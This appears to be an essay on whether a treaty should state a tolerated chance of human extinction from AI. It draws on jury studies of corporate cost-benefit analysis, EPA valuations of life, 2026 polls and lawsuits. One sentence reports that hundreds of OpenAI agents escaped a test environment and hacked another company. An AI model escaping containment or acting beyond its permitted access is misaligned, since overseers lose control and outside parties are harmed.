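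In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Yale Law Journal, 2025), Jaeger gave 1,046 people short negligence cases that stated in plain language the cost of a precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the harm. Participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution cost less than the expected harm, so they weighed costs and benefits to some extent. But they also judged defendants more harshly as the expected harm rose, even when the precaution cost more than it was worth. Probability had the strongest effect. The pattern held for property damage and physical injury, for individuals and companies, and even when participants were told exactly what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

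These results are more encouraging for supporters of a numeric ceiling than Viscusi's are. If people care especially about probability, negotiators might reduce opposition by making the ceiling stricter. People might also find a one-in-a-million chance of losing everyone less unreasonable than a policy certain to kill 8,200 people a year, although the expected deaths are the same. But Jaeger's cases involved ordinary accidents, and nobody knows whether probability would still matter most when the possible harm is human extinction.

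The results also count against a purely economic defence of the clause. Even if a minister argued that the benefits of AI outweigh the expected harm, many people would still think the risk too large to impose on them.

### What companies learned

Viscusi argues that car makers learned from lawsuits to stop analysing safety. He lists eleven punitive awards of at least $100 million in motor-vehicle injury cases, ten of them against car makers. In five of those ten, a company's risk analysis was part of the case against it. For instance, a jury in South Carolina awarded $250 million in 1997 after learning that Chrysler had rejected a stronger door latch costing 50 cents a vehicle.

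His main example of the result is General Motors, which in 2014 began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while someone was driving. If it did, the engine would lose power and the airbags might not open in a crash. An engineering manager had written in 2005 that a better switch would cost 90 cents a car, plus $400,000 for machinery. By 2007 the company had estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it waited another seven years to begin one.

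General Motors initially linked 13 deaths to the switch. At the transport department's value of $9.1 million a life, preventing them was worth $118 million, more than the estimated cost of the recall. Viscusi concedes that this calculation relies on hindsight. By January 2015, the administrator of the company's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which would raise the benefit to $455 million.

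Viscusi found no sign that General Motors had done this calculation. The company's own 315-page investigation report mentioned no safety study of the switch. It described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should happen but nobody intended to do it, and the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at each other to show that someone else was responsible.

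General Motors had also told employees to avoid certain words in reports, including lurid terms such as "deathtrap", "apocalyptic" and "you're toast", but also "defect", "problem", "serious" and "safety". Another memo gave "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" as an example of an unhelpful comment. Officials classified the faulty switch as a matter of customer convenience.

The word list shows that General Motors was afraid of what its documents might reveal in court, but not that the Pinto and Malibu verdicts made it abandon cost-benefit analysis. Viscusi admits that he can't prove that connection. A company that knows about a fault has reason to avoid writing "defect" whether or not anyone has priced a life. Companies may also have continued their analyses in private. Viscusi's list of cases includes only those that ended in enormous awards, so it can't show how often an analysis helped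 a company or did no harm.

Avoiding the subject didn't save General Motors much money either. The regulator fined it $35 million, the legal maximum, and its recalls in 2014 cost $4.1 billion.

Viscusi proposes protecting companies that follow the government's methods. If an analysis showed that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but its opponents could not use it against the company. If the analysis favoured the feature and the company left it out anyway, the company would lose this protection. A similar rule might encourage AI developers to write down their estimates of extinction risk, especially now that they face lawsuits over the dangers of their systems. But it would also prevent injured people from using some of the best evidence of what a developer knew.

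### From companies to governments

A government that signed the ministers' clause would differ from these companies in ways that could help it. It would not be selling a product for profit, and Anderson's lawyer said the jurors wanted to tell General Motors that human life mattered more than profits. Ford became notorious for the $200,000 figure even though the regulator had produced it, but the regulator hadn't designed a dangerous car. If ministers use a number to let AI companies proceed, they will look more like the managers who acted on the figure than the regulator that supplied it.

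Viscusi's largest effect, on the size of punitive awards, may not apply to governments. Courts rarely award punitive damages against a state, and voters decide whether to keep a government in office, which is closer to deciding whether to punish a company than how much it should pay. In Viscusi's first study, 85% of participants chose to punish the company even when it had done no analysis, and an analysis did little to change that share. If voters behave similarly, ministers could lose support for permitting a dangerous technology whether or not they state the risk, and leaving out the number would protect them less than the dollar awards suggest.

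A judge cut Grimshaw's punitive award by 97%, but nobody can moderate an election result afterwards. Voters may also know only their newspaper's version of the story, whereas jurors hear both sides for weeks or months.

Juries also judge after the harm has happened. In an escalator case that Viscusi cites, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that an injured passenger appears before a jury "as a person, not a probability". Jurors don't see the people a design has protected, and a repair costing a few dollars looks trivial beside one burned child. Voters would first see the clause when there were no victims, so their reaction should be milder. Extinction would leave nobody to hold the government responsible. But if an AI system caused a smaller disaster while the treaty was in force, the public would read the clause as the Anderson jury read Ivey's memo, with identifiable victims in mind.

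Governments could easily start avoiding written analysis too. Officials know that inquiries, leaks and freedom of information requests can make their papers public. If ministers decide that a tolerated probability of extinction is too dangerous to publish, their advisers may conclude that it is too dangerous to estimate, and start describing the risk in noncommittal language. People who want to leave the number out of the treaty therefore need a way to keep the analysis going, such as an independent body that publishes estimates without declaring any of them tolerable.

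## Governments and the value of a statistical life

American regulators also put a price on deaths, and unlike Ford and General Motors, they publish it. The figure, called the value of a statistical life, is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Departments multiply it by the number of deaths a proposed rule would prevent and compare the result with the rule's cost. They have done this for about forty years, long enough to give some idea of when the public objects.

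### How the figure works

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of questions and answers from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains the figure with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. If they all get that reduction, one fewer of them will die that year on average, though nobody can tell which one. Together they would pay

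$100 × 100,000 = $10 million

for one expected death avoided, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in risk gives the same answer.

Economists base most American estimates of the value of a statistical life on how much more workers earn for riskier jobs. Viscusi, whose mock juries punished companies for using such figures, puts the average at about $9 million. The average American worker has a 1 in 25,000 chance of dying at work each year and, on this estimate, earns about $360 a year extra for taking that risk.

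The $10 million figure only measures what people give up to be slightly safer, and it depends on how much they have to spend. None of the 100,000 people has agreed to die for that sum. Most people would refuse such an offer, and few could raise $10 million to escape certain death. Viscusi cites Indian studies with a median of about $1.4 million, compared with $7 million in American ones. The name wrongly makes it sound as if an Indian is worth a fifth of an American. The EPA concedes that the term can suggest, like a mugger's "Your money or your life!?", a price on individual lives.

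### The cost of calling lives priceless

In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, proposed a rule on informing workers about hazards. According to Viscusi, the agency considered the lives the rule would save too sacred to value, so it counted only the lost earnings and medical bills from each death, which it called the "cost of death". The White House budget office rejected the rule because the costs exceeded the benefits.

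The agency appealed to Vice President George H. W. Bush, and Viscusi was brought in to resolve the dispute. The agency had declined to price lives, but the "cost of death" it used instead gave them a very low price in practice. Viscusi replaced that figure with a value of $3 million per statistical life, about ten times as much. The benefits then exceeded the costs even under the budget office's other assumptions, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

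Viscusi is describing his own success here, but he doesn't think economic reasoning alone persuaded other agencies to adopt the method. It also had obvious political appeal, because it multiplied the estimated benefits of their rules by ten. In 2015 he wrote that controversy over the measure was "substantially muted" in government and among researchers.

### The senior discount

In 2003, the public noticed that President George W. Bush's administration had assigned a lower value to older people's lives in its analysis of Clear Skies, a plan to reduce pollution from power plants. Seelye and Tierney (2003) reported that an alternative calculation in the analysis valued people under 70 at $3.7 million each and older people at $2.3 million, about 37% less. An analysis of snowmobile pollution used the same discount, which came from surveys in Britain.

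The main analysis of Clear Skies, which didn't apply the discount, put the benefits at $93 billion. The alternative analysis, which did, put them at $11 billion, still about twice the cost. The discount can't account for most of that gap, because cutting the value of every life saved by 37% would only have lowered the total to about $59 billion. Other assumptions must have lowered the estimate more, but campaigners found the discount much easier to explain.

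Conservationists called it the "senior death discount". In April, the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* described a small protest where demonstrators wore stickers advertising a 37% senior discount. The EPA was holding meetings around the country at the time to listen to older Americans. At the last one, in Baltimore on 7 May, its head, Christie Whitman, announced that the agency would stop using the discount. She said the EPA had never based a decision on it and, according to Grist, that she was not "in the business of putting a price on life". However, the agency kept using the value of a statistical life and returned to a single value for everybody.

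The environmental group NRDC complained in *Cheapening the Value Of Life* that a proposed rule on diesel engines had merely moved the discount to a "sensitivity" analysis at the end.

The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten defended the discount with a story about a fire chief who must choose between rescuing old people and toddlers, which presented it as what Tetlock's experiments call a tragic trade-off. The Center for Effective Government replied in *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* that a real fire chief would have enough pumps for both, and that a town without them would throw out its mayor. Opponents of the ministers' clause could make the same kind of reply to a minister who says that some risk of extinction is unavoidable.

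The administration's discount for older people provoked older voters, and better data would not have supported it. Viscusi finds from wage data that the value of a statistical life rises and then falls over a working life, but is still higher at 65 than at 18. Adjusting the Clear Skies analysis to follow this pattern gives about the same benefits as making no adjustment for age.

### The cut that took four years to become news

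In July 2008 an Associated Press story, which CBS News ran as *Life Not Worth As Much, Says Gov't Agency*, reported that the EPA had lowered the value of a statistical life by almost $1 million. From 1996 to 2003 the agency had generally used about $7.8 million in 2008 dollars. In 2004 its air office cut the figure by 8% for a major pollution rule. Then, in a May 2008 rule on trains and boats, it left out a year's adjustment for inflation, which brought the figure to $6.9 million.

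The reporters showed why this mattered with a hypothetical rule that costs $18 billion and prevents 2,500 deaths. At $7.8 million per life, the benefits are $19.5 billion and exceed the cost, but at $6.9 million they are only $17.25 billion, and the agency might drop the rule.

William Becker, who represented state and local air regulators, said the EPA seemed to be "cooking the books". Al McGartland, an economist at the agency, answered that the new figure was its best estimate of what consumers would pay to reduce similar risks. But the agency had reached that figure by roughly splitting the difference between two reviews of the research, one by Viscusi that gave $8.8 million and another that gave $2 million to $3.3 million. Granger Morgan, who chaired the EPA's Science Advisory Board, called this kind of number-crunching "basically numerology". Viscusi objected that the value has to rise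 as people get richer.

The EPA later went back to its older figure of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, explaining that the air office's lower estimate had never gone through peer review. As of its January 2026 update, the agency's question-and-answer page still recommended the older figure, adjusted to the year of the analysis.

The larger of the two cuts became a scandal four years after it was made. The Associated Press found it only by going through more than a dozen years of cost-benefit analyses. The air office used the lower figure during those four years, but few people outside the field knew about it.

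### New names for the same number

In 2010 the EPA proposed replacing the term "value of a statistical life" with "value of mortality risk reduction" and reporting the figure in dollars per micro-risk, a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In the agency's example, people pay $100 to remove ten micro-risks, so the value is $10 per micro-risk instead of $10 million per life. The data and the results would stay the same, but people would be less likely to mistake the figure for the price of a person.

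Cameron (2010), in *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life*, argued for dropping the term. She thought it a reasonable label for economists but needlessly "incendiary" to everyone else, and expected a better one to make people more willing to accept cost-benefit analysis. She proposed "willingness to swap" other goods and services for a micro-risk reduction, which mentions neither life nor money.

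Neither name caught on. The EPA's advisers reviewed its proposal in 2011, but the agency's page still lists the new term as a proposal, and the EPA (2024) guidelines use the old one. So nobody knows whether a better name would have prevented any protest. A better name probably would not have helped in 2003, because a 37% discount is the same whether the unit is a life or a micro-risk.

### Air-pollution rules without the number

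Joselow (2026) reported in *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* on 12 January that the EPA would no longer count the money value of the health benefits from reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). Those reductions had accounted for most of the benefits in many of its air rules. The EPA didn't renounce the value of a statistical life, but it stopped using it for the pollutants where it had made the most difference.

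In its analysis of a new rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) said that its past practice had often given the public "a false sense of precision". According to the agency, single best estimates made the effects look better understood than they were, and an average benefit per ton of pollution did not account for where the pollution went or how many people lived there. The agency also considered the effects less certain in places that already met national air standards. It said it would stop putting money values on these benefits until it was confident enough in its models.

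Some businesses had wanted a change for years. Jeff Holmstead of the law firm Bracewell (2026) said the change could address their complaint that the government gave too much weight to fine particles when setting limits on other pollutants, such as mercury.

The turbine analysis says that studies associate fine particles with premature death, but doesn't estimate how many deaths the rule would cause or prevent. It does estimate that the rule would save companies roughly $34 million to $87 million over eight years.

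The economists Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) answered the agency point by point in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. They wrote that the EPA had published ranges and confidence intervals for decades, and that expert panels had repeatedly approved its methods. They added that the national air standards are policy decisions, and that the evidence doesn't show pollution below those levels is harmless. Cost estimates are uncertain too, but the agency still published them, with only a few lines about their uncertainty.

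Hubbell once led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so he is defending his own work. But he and Krupnick are right that leaving out a benefit is not a neutral way to handle uncertainty. When an analysis gives costs in dollars but describes benefits only in words, readers can easily treat the benefits as zero. An agency worried about false precision could have published a wider range of estimates.

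### Where the argument went

The EPA had some reason to think that leaving out estimates of deaths would spare it criticism. In June 2025, when it proposed repealing limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, its analysis still estimated the resulting deaths. A campaign group promptly issued a press release, *Trump EPA Analysis* (2025), with a headline saying the repeal would cause thousands of deaths.

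The agency finalised most of that repeal in September 2026 and estimated in a fact sheet that it would save up to $310 billion (EPA, 2026). In November, Hubbell and other researchers estimated in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* that this repeal, together with finished and proposed rollbacks for cars, would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For power plants alone, they valued the lost health benefits at more than double the EPA's estimated savings.

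So opponents could still quote a number, but the agency no longer controlled it. This helped the EPA in one way, because it can dismiss an outside estimate more easily than its own. But it also gave critics a new complaint. One Green Planet's *Petition* (2026) protested that the agency was "dropping the dollar value of human lives" from its pollution calculations. Twenty-two years earlier, Ackerman and Heinzerling had attacked that dollar value while arguing for stronger regulation.

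Leaving out the benefits can even weaken the government's own case. The EPA also repealed tighter limits on toxic pollution from coal plants in 2026. According to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*, the agency estimated in 2024 that those limits would bring $430 million in health and climate benefits and cost companies $860 million. By those figures the repeal was worth making, but the EPA can't easily make that argument if it won't put a value on health benefits.

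### Whether changes provoke more than levels

Americans protested in 2003 about an unequal value and in 2008 about a lower one, after two decades in which the figure had caused little public anger. Perhaps a change in the value provokes people more than its size does. A voter who hears that the government values a statistical life at $7.8 million has nothing to compare it with. When it drops to $6.9 million, she can compare it with the old figure and see that somebody in office decided to lower it.

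If this is right, a government could suffer more politically for loosening a treaty's limit on extinction risk than for publishing it. For example, ministers might stay in office after signing a clause that tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, then lose office for raising the limit to one in 100,000.

The figure has also gone up, with much less fuss. The Transportation Department raised its value twice while the EPA was lowering its own, and the Associated Press gave this one sentence in a story about the EPA's cut. Coplan, writing on an environmental law blog at Pace University, notes that the Food and Drug Administration used $5 million in 2008 and $7.9 million when it proposed new warnings for cigarette packets. That is a 58% increase, compared with the EPA's 11% cut. Coplan says industry prefers methods based on surveys or lost wages, so businesses may well dislike such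 increases, but they tend to argue about methods rather than protest publicly.

It seems more likely, then, that people object to changes that protect them less. This also fits 2026, when environmental campaigners objected after the EPA stopped applying the value of a statistical life to fine particles and ozone. A higher value justifies more protection, whereas a higher tolerated probability of extinction allows more danger, so raising the limit in a treaty would be like the 2008 cut. Lowering the limit should provoke much less objection. Governments that understood this might set a lax limit at first to avoid having to raise it later, which would be bad for anyone who wants a strict one from the start.

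Ministers could also weaken a ceiling without changing the number. In its second step in 2008, the EPA only left out an inflation adjustment. Under an AI treaty, assessors might switch to a method that gives lower estimates of extinction risk, and systems that had been over the limit would become legal. If the 2008 case is a guide, the public might not notice for years and would then assume the worst.

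The record is much weaker evidence that publishing a number does little political damage in the first place. The value of a statistical life entered American government through technical documents that few voters read, and even the 2004 cut went unnoticed until reporters looked for it. People may have been quiet because they didn't know about the figure, not because they accepted it. They would know about a clause on human extinction, because it would be on front pages the day ministers signed it.

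These disputes are also few, all American, and well known because people got angry. Viscusi has compiled the values that agencies used in about 100 regulatory analyses. Counting the news stories that followed each rise and fall in those values would test the idea better than the famous cases can.

### Ten dollars each

A minister might try to defend the clause with the same arithmetic. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year is one micro-risk for every person alive. At $10 per micro-risk, the total for 8.2 billion people is $82 billion a year. If AI's benefits to the world were worth more than that, the clause would pass a cost-benefit test.

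This would misuse the figure. Economists estimate it from people who accept slightly more danger at work or pay for a safer car, and who expect their children and country to outlive them. According to the EPA's page, many people will pay more to reduce a risk when the reduction also protects others. The EPA Science Advisory Board found the research on this effect too undeveloped to adjust the figure, even for ordinary pollution. The $82 billion also treats extinction as 8.2 billion separate deaths and leaves out future generations.

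Using each country's own value of a statistical life would make matters worse. Poorer people can pay less for safety, so the clause would look cheaper the more of the risk fell on poor countries. Ministers would be valuing lives in those countries less, just as the senior discount valued older people's lives less.

Regulators also use the value of a statistical life mainly to decide how much to spend on reducing dangers that already exist. If they set the figure too low, people go without some protection they should have had, but a later government can correct it. The ministers' clause would allow companies to create a new danger up to a stated limit. If that limit turned out to be too high, humanity might go extinct before a later government could lower it.

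## Public reaction to stated odds of extinction from AI

Few voters saw the documents in which regulators put a price on lives. But in September 2026, news outlets around the world repeated a senior Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of human extinction was above 10%. The episode showed how people respond when someone who works on AI puts a number on the danger. It did not test the ministers' clause, because nobody had declared the risk acceptable.

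### The week of the resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts on X on 8 September. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). He had worked at Anthropic for about four months, and he said he had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value because he left two months before his shares would have vested.

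The widely quoted number came from Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent AI under control. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and was referring to future systems without proper safeguards. Headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* omitted that qualification.

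Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for Coxon's thread on X at 100 million people on 10 September, and by 13 September paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views. X counts views rather than people, so the number of readers was smaller. Paddo calculates that the thread drew 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, which implies about six million for Leike.

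Other researchers backed the warning. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but paddo notes that he then published a plan to keep building AI.

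Officials were divided. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators on AI's dangers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Two months later Congress had still not regulated the technology.

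### Why earlier figures caused less alarm

Hubinger's estimate was not unusually high. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk put the risk as high as 20%, and Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". All three men were far better known than Hubinger, but none of their figures had caused a comparable panic, so the size of his estimate can't explain the difference in reaction.

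His wording may explain some of it. "Really, really badly" leaves listeners to imagine the outcome, whereas Hubinger specified that everyone would die and gave a period of ten years. But Hinton had also spoken of extinction, so plain language can't be the whole explanation.

Coxon had just given up his shares, which probably mattered more. When the head of an AI company warns that its product could end civilisation, people can suspect a boast about how powerful the product is. Many suspected Hubinger of this too, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. They could not easily accuse Coxon of the same thing. But Leike had also left OpenAI over safety and drew far fewer readers, so a resignation alone doesn't guarantee attention.

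The admission that Anthropic had no plan must have made the number more frightening. A surgeon who puts the risk of an operation at 10% and explains how the team will manage it sounds less alarming than one who gives the same figure and adds that nobody knows what to do. Readers also had more evidence that people could lose control of AI than when the earlier estimates came out, because in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked another company.

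All these things happened at once, so nobody can separate their effects. The earlier figures also ranged only from 10% to 25%. People may well respond the same way to any number in that range and still respond differently to a one-in-a-million chance.

### An estimate heard as a tolerance

Hubinger estimated a 10% chance of extinction but didn't call that risk tolerable. Axios explains that such a figure can be shorthand within an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside heard a safety alarm. Axios compares this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. If Boeing kept building the aircraft, passengers would conclude that it had accepted the risk.

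Paddo draws the same conclusion about Anthropic from Amodei's response. He argues that if Amodei agreed with the man who had resigned, their disagreement must have been about whether to go on rather than about the facts.

The inference is not entirely fair, because what a company tolerates by continuing depends on what would happen if it stopped. Suppose Anthropic thought the total risk was 10% and would fall only to 9.9% if it stopped, because its rivals would carry on. By continuing, it would be tolerating an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk. If it thought its safety research made its rivals' systems safer, it could even believe it was lowering the total. People may find this argument self-serving, but it means a developer's estimate of the total risk is a poor guide to how much risk it would accept if the choice were its own.

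Governments could not rely on this defence to the same extent. A treaty is meant to bind the rivals, so its signatories would be choosing the total risk from everyone it covers. If they permit development that carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, they are tolerating that chance.

### Polls before and after

Polls about extinction from AI have produced very different results. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey for Yahoo News in October 2025, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. That same month, the Australian pollster Roy Morgan asked 1,413 people a yes-or-no question, and 25% said AI presented a risk of extinction. In The Argument's mid-2026 poll, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of American voters said extinction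 from AI was likely.

Two polls followed within weeks of Hubinger's statement. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026; roughly, "Poll: most Americans think the risk of AI destroying humanity is real") reports a survey that Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its figures match the 63% in Common Dreams' headline. The other poll is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

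| Poll | Date and country | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan | October 2025, Australia | Does AI present a risk of human extinction in the next two decades? | 25% yes |
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025, US | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | May–June 2026, US | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
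| Public First for Politico | September 2026, US | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 46% substantial or moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026, US | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

The table's rise from 27% in June to 73% in September doesn't necessarily show a surge of fear, because Quinnipiac asked about concern, and a person can be concerned about something unlikely. The two American polls taken before the resignation already differ by 26 points.

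Repeating a question is a better way to detect change. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answer hardly moved, with 53% expecting more harm in September. This suggests that the episode did not transform how Americans feel about AI in general, though the question was not about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period and reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed almost level, at 45% and then 44%. A growing gap like this would make it harder for the United States to ratify a treaty, which takes two-thirds of the Senate and therefore usually needs votes from both parties.

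In Politico's September poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced systems and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac's poll that month offered more options, and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that people want to slow development without stopping it. Most people who favor slowing down presumably know that slower development would still be risky, so they don't seem to insist on zero risk.

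Politico's pollsters came closest to asking about a trade. In the week after Hubinger's statement, 43% of their sample would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% were willing to take the risk to keep the American lead. Fiske and Tetlock's theory predicts less outrage over accepting danger in exchange for national power than in exchange for money. The result is compatible with that prediction, but the poll included no version about money for comparison.

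### What Australians would trade

Psychologists at the University of Queensland asked more precise questions in a survey of 933 Australians, completed before the end of 2025. Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, describes the results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). The survey asked about "catastrophic" risk, which is broader than extinction and could include an engineered pandemic or a nuclear strike. As he summarises the questions and answers:

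- 94% expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The aviation standard could mean two very different limits, so ministers and their opponents could both claim the support of the 94%. Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight and the worldwide toll at about 150 deaths a year. For one person, the ministers' clause would add as much risk as taking 30 flights a year, which many business travellers do without hesitation. For the world as a whole, its 8,200 expected deaths a year are about 55 times aviation's toll. Matching that toll would require a ceiling of about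 one in 55 million a year, not far from the laxer end of the limit Russell proposes.

The third question is closest to the clause, because it asks people to accept a stated risk for stated benefits. If half refused, the other half either accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe or did not rule it out. Spread over a century, 1% is about one in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the ministers' figure. So a large share of the public will consider accepting some risk of disaster if the benefits are valuable enough. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any ratio attached to survival disgusts everybody.

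However, the question offered a very good trade. The benefits were certain and shared by everyone, and 20 more years of life for each person seems much more like saving lives than gaining money. No treaty could promise similar benefits. People also answered in private about a hypothetical choice, which is easier than forgiving a minister who makes that choice for them.

The people who refused may not all be absolutists. Someone who rejects a 1% risk might accept one in a million, just as many of Baron and Leshner's participants relented when the risk was tiny. To find out how many people would refuse any number, the researchers would have had to keep lowering the risk. That number hardly matters to the prudential case, since an opposition party that started with the support of even half of those who refused could make ratification very difficult.

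Answers to the delay question show how much the starting point matters. The delay would still leave a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, and 80% supported it. At least 30% of the sample must have supported the delay and also refused the 1% bargain. Those answers can be consistent, because the delay's risk is half as large. But the delay question started from an existing 5% danger, while the bargain appeared to create a new one. Berman and Kupor's experiments showed the same pattern.

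Only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. A government that announced a ceiling on the risk of extinction might get credit for acting, as long as voters didn't see the figure as a favour to the companies.

### Fear without priority

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not name AI as one of their top issues. The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, also asked respondents for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, while about 2% thought it likely and did. Those who thought extinction likely named AI only slightly more often than everyone else, at roughly 7% compared with about 5%.

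Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. They suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their lives. In a separate survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked well below problems such as war and unemployment.

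Trippenbach and colleagues looked for messages that would mobilise the public, and they did not expect talk of extinction to do it. They thought a blunt warning could catch people's attention but that most would then dismiss it, so Coxon's thread only partly challenges their view. SmarterArticles describes a similar reaction in September, when people read about the warning, perhaps mentioned it to someone in the room, and within the hour asked a chatbot to draft an email.

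This might reassure ministers, since voters who don't act on a 10% risk of extinction seem unlikely to bring down a government over one in a million. But those messages gave voters no one in their own government to blame for the danger, and a signed clause would. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it.

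### Warnings as evidence in court

Lawyers paid attention to the warnings even if most voters moved on. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's unfair competition law and claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence at all.

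In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs build much of their opening argument from the defendants' own statements, with which they agree. They quote Amodei's 25%, Musk's phrase "civilization destruction" and a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. They also cite a document that Anthropic had filed that week for its sale of shares, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

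The leaders' public statements make the plaintiffs' case easier, because plaintiffs would normally have to persuade a court that the danger was real and that the companies knew about it. The plaintiffs also call the odds "intolerably high", though none of the leaders had called them tolerable. Because the companies kept building, the plaintiffs treat the estimates as proof of tolerance, just as many readers had treated Hubinger's.

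The plaintiffs quote remarks by Altman and Musk that contain no probability, so leaving out percentages would not have protected the companies. A company selling shares also has to warn investors about serious risks. Slowing down would not have kept the companies out of court either. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a September suit in which subscribers accused four of them of agreeing to slow development, which the subscribers said made their subscriptions less valuable.

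The non-profits' suit shows that experienced lawyers consider stated odds useful, but not that such odds lose cases, because no court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny reported them on 13 November. The full title of the plaintiffs' press release, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

A treaty ceiling would give future plaintiffs an official limit on tolerable risk, which they currently lack. They could compare a chief executive's estimate of 25% with the treaty's limit of one in a million and argue that the company had admitted a breach. The company would answer that the 25% was the chance of things going badly, over no stated period, and not the chance of extinction from its own systems. Its lawyers might also tell employees to stop publishing estimates, much as General Motors discouraged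 its staff from writing "defect". Treaty inspectors would then lose one of their better sources of information about the danger.

### A far smaller number from a government

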